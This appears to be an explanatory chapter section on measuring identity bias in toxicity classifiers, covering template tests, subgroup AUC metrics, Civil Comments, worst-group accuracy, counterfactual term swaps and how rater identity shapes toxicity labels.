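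Tests of chatbots must also establish when a change in the input should change the answer. A person's age matters in a question about medication but rarely in a request to proofread a letter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) introduces about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, each labelled for whether that information affects what a correct response requires. Domain experts helped write the labelling rules, and a language model applied them. When the information is relevant, a model that gives the same answer to both prompts could be wrong.

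## Measuring bias toward groups named in the text

An editing test can show that a toxicity classifier reacts to a group's name, but not how many harmless comments about the group it wrongly flags. To measure that, researchers choose the groups in advance and compare the classifier's errors on texts that mention them.

### Template sentences and error rates

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and found several over-represented in toxic Wikipedia comments. "Queer", for example, appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments but only 0.06% of all comments. Few real comments contain words this rare, so the researchers created test comments by inserting every term into the same templates. These include harmless templates, such as "I am (term)" and "(term) people are just like everyone else", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all (term)".

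Filling the templates with identity terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The wording of each template determines the correct label, and every term appears in the same contexts. If a classifier flags more harmless sentences with "gay" than with "Canadian", the difference must come from how it handles the two terms.

For each term t, the false-positive rate FPRₜ is the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate FNRₜ is the share of toxic ones it misses. Dixon and colleagues add up how far the terms deviate from the rates for all templates together:

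False-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False-negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Both sums are zero when every term has the same error rates, as separation requires for yes-or-no decisions. Adding 4,620 harmless passages about the affected groups to the training data reduced the false-positive sum from 74.1 to 52.9 and the false-negative sum from 36.7 to 30.7. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead raised the false-positive sum to 77.7, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. For one run, a sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these totals probably combine the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average false-positive gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is still large.

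How fair a classifier looks can also depend on whether you compare error rates by their difference or their ratio. When Reichert and colleagues rebalanced their training data, the reported false-positive rate of a logistic regression rose from 3% to 10% on comments that mention an identity, and from 1% to 6% on other comments. The ratio fell from 3 to about 1.7, which looks fairer, but the difference grew from 2 to 4 percentage points.

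### Ranking comments across groups

Error rates depend on the score above which a website hides a comment, and this threshold varies between websites. AUC needs no threshold because it is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But calculating AUC separately for each group can hide a bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". Its AUC was 0.93 both for those comments and for comments containing "tall", because inflating every score in a group doesn't change the order of the comments within it. For all the comments together, AUC was only 0.79.

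*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore also compares comments that mention a group with the remaining comments, called the background. In the names of its metrics, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
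| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model can't tell attacks on the group from harmless mentions |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | Mention the group | Harmless mentions score too high, which leads to false alarms |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Mention the group | Background | Toxic comments that mention the group score too low, which leads to misses |

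A small invented example has two comments of each kind:

| Comments | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments about the group outscore both harmless ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the model correctly orders three of the four pairs of a toxic background comment and a harmless mention of the group. In the fourth pair, the harmless comment scores 0.70 and the toxic one 0.60, so a site using a single threshold can't hide the toxic comment without also hiding the harmless one.

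Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective, the toxicity detector. Before the later version, its developers had added harmless training text in the way Dixon and colleagues describe. These are the results for "gay" on the template sentences:

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

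A harmless sentence containing "gay" received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it about 43% of the time in the earlier version and about 16% of the time in the later one. Both versions date from 2019 or earlier, so these figures illustrate the measures but don't describe the current product.

The improvement looks smaller if you compare harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues measure this with the average equality gap, which is 0 when neither set tends to score higher and 0.5 when one always does. For harmless sentences with "gay", it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Such a sentence still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time, though it outscored toxic sentences less often than before. A website that hides sentences scoring above a low threshold could therefore still hide many more harmless sentences about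 gay people than about other subjects.

### Civil Comments and worst-group accuracy

People seldom write like the templates, so Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million real comments from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted discussions of online articles until it closed in 2017. Crowd workers rated the toxicity of every comment and, for 450,000 of them, recorded which identities the comment mentions. Human readers can recognize that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people, which a search for identity terms would miss. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people.

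Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The later version improved mainly on comments shorter than 100 characters, where its developers had added most of the harmless text. It did not improve even on short comments about Black or Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no text.

Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, trained 16 models on this data and averaged each measure across identities. The RoBERTa version with the best overall AUC (0.982) had a BNSP AUC of 0.960 and a BPSN AUC of 0.901. BPSN AUC was lower than BNSP AUC in all their models, from which they conclude that the models associate identities with insults and so produce false alarms.

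This is probably only part of the problem, because subgroup AUC was even lower, at 0.881 for that model, and was the lowest of the three measures for most of the other models. Inflated scores for a group can't explain this, because they don't change the order of comments within the group. Either the models also have trouble telling attacks from harmless comments when both mention the group, or the labels for such comments are less consistent.

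Many papers instead report a single figure, worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. The version of Civil Comments in the benchmark *WILDS* (2020) covers eight identities. Each identity has one group of toxic comments and one of harmless comments, making 16 groups, and a comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups. Accuracy on a harmless group is 1 minus its false-positive rate, and accuracy on a toxic group is 1 minus its false-negative rate. Without the division by label, equal accuracy for two identities could hide that a model's errors are mostly false positives for one and mostly false negatives for the other.

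DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. This gap seems to come mostly from the shortage of toxic comments in the training data. Accuracy was generally lower on toxic comments. For example, the model caught only 57.4% of toxic comments about religions other than Christianity and Islam. When the researchers gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training, without using identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Group-DRO, which does use identity labels and focuses training on the group with the highest error, reached 70.0%. This 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

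Results from 2025 follow the same pattern. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) introduces a training method that uses BERT's internal representation of each comment. It penalizes the classifier for using differences between groups with the same label, and rewards it for using differences between labels within a group. The table gives percent accuracy on Civil Comments.

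| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4 | 63.7 |
| Group-DRO | 81.8 | 70.6 |
| Resampling for imbalanced labels | 82.2 | 73.3 |
| New method | 81.7 | 74.0 |

The new method beats ordinary training by ten points but simple resampling by only 0.7 points, a difference within the variation between runs. Results from different papers are hard to compare, since ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% in *WILDS* and 63.7% in this comparison.

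You also can't tell from a worst-group figure what kind of error the model makes. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group for one quickly trained model was harmless comments that mention Black people. Its accuracy on them was 44.0%, so it wrongly flagged more than half as toxic. This is the opposite error from missing toxic comments about minority religions, and a website would need a different fix for each.

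### Swapping one group for another

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measure bias by replacing one identity term with another in the same comment. Their ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. For a comment x and its altered versions x′, they define the gap as

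gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′

where f is the classifier's score. They then average the gaps over all comments that contain an identity term. This is a test of the model's counterfactual invariance, limited to a list of words.

They also tried three ways of reducing the gap. The first replaces every identity term with the same neutral marker, so the model can't tell which group a comment mentions. The second adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped. The third penalizes the model when it scores the original and swapped comments differently. The table shows average gaps on harmless comments, both for 35 terms used in training and for others held back. It also shows the scores of two sentences.

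| Training method | Gap, training terms | Gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Neutral marker | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The neutral marker passes the test perfectly, but the model now gives both harmless sentences a probability above 50% of being toxic. A swap detects unequal treatment but doesn't measure whether the treatment is correct. The repairs also did little for terms outside the training list. The strong penalty almost eliminated the gap for listed terms but reduced it by only about a sixth for unlisted terms.

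The test is hardest to interpret when the swap changes whether a comment is toxic. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in the common insult "That's so gay" produces a harmless remark. A model that must score both equally will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Garg and colleagues therefore focus on harmless comments of at most ten words, where they expect swaps to create attacks less often. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power".

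To see how equal treatment affected accuracy, the researchers compared the strongly penalized model with the ordinary one on comments with identity terms. The penalized model got 83 comments wrong that the ordinary model had got right, and corrected only 20 of the ordinary model's errors. In 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term could change the comment's toxicity. This supports their explanation that the model lost useful information about which group a comment attacks, but it leaves about two-thirds of the new errors unexplained. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it did not reveal the added errors.

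One option is to label each pair for whether the change of group should matter, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does for chatbot prompts. Some sentences also need more than one change. To make "Christians go to church" a sensible sentence about Jews, you also have to change "church" to "synagogue". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses a language model to write such versions and tests Perspective on them. In its comparison of methods, deleting the identity term often left a broken sentence. Plain substitution produced good versions more often than the language model did, although the choice of topic and word list may have favoured substitution.

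An auditor can use the same swap on a large language model that a website prompts to judge toxicity. The swap changes only the group named, so it avoids the weakness of *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, which compared verdicts on different comments for each group. If the model returns only a verdict, the auditor can count how often the verdict changes but has no scores to rank.

### When the labels are skewed

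Error rates, AUCs and worst-group accuracy are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. If raters mark a fifth of the harmless comments about a group as toxic, a model that reproduces their labels exactly will have AUCs of 1 and a worst-group accuracy of 100%, even though it wrongly flags those comments.

Swapping one group's name for another doesn't depend on toxicity labels in this way, as long as someone can judge that the text remains harmless. If the raters reacted to the group's name, the model's toxicity score should fall when another name replaces it. But changing the name might not reveal the bias if the raters misread the group's slang. A swap also wouldn't reveal bias against a dialect, since people who write in it may not mention any group.

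Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of raters affects toxicity ratings in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They gave the same 25,500 Civil Comments to three pools of raters in the United States. One pool identified as LGBTQ, one as African American, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

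On average, the control raters' odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ raters' and not clearly different from the African American raters'. The differences were larger for threats, where the control raters' odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ raters' and 29% lower than the African American raters'.

The average differences were small, but the pools disagreed more on some individual comments, in both directions. Each specialized pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. Two groups of five from the same pool would also differ this much on some comments, so identity can explain only part of the 12%. Still, four out of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All of the LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, gave a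 toxic rating to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

Of the comments with strong disagreement, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those whose average ratings matched exactly. Goyal and colleagues conclude that comments about a group need raters from that group. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because they had chosen two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two groups. The 71% is therefore only slightly above the share expected from the sample.

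They then trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings and measured its AUC on three test sets, including HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors.

| Test set | Control raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' judgements scored best on two test sets and worst on Civil Comments, whose labels come from a general pool of crowd workers. Its low score there could mean that it makes more mistakes or that LGBTQ raters disagree with those crowd workers, and AUC can't distinguish the two. Using raters from one group also doesn't remove bias against others. The model trained on African American raters' judgements had a better BPSN AUC than the control model for "Muslim", but a worse one for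 "gay" and "queer".

### What group measures miss and word-level methods find

A group measure can show that a classifier treats harmless comments about gay people as toxic, but not why. The classifier may be reacting to the word "gay", to words such as "sin" that often occur in the same discussions, or to patterns in faulty labels. Each cause needs a different repair. Removing one word at a time can separate the first two causes, as can examining the errors more closely. Among comments containing identity terms, Zhao and colleagues compared those that BERT wrongly flagged as toxic with those it flagged correctly. The wrongly flagged comments tended to be more factual in tone, which suggests that BERT gave too little weight to how a comment discussed the group.

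Word-level methods don't measure a trained model's errors. A high z-score for "gay" shows that the word is skewed toward one label in the data, but not how many harmless comments a model will flag or whether the model makes similar errors for other groups. Finding that out requires separate error rates for each group.

Group measures also depend on listing the right groups. The crowd workers who labelled Civil Comments chose from a fixed list of identities, and *WILDS* reduces this list to eight. A classifier could score well on all eight and still do poorly on comments about an unlisted group or a combination such as Black women. Automatic pattern searches can help find groups missing from the list. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava's system proposed patterns for most of the identity groups in Civil Comments without seeing the identity labels.

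Some errors involve no demographic group. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) inserted celebrities' names after the words "I hate". The sentence's toxicity score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. A test built on a list of identity terms would miss this difference because the list contains none of these names. It would also miss the classifier that learned to treat "football" as a sign of abuse, even though harmless posts about football would be removed.
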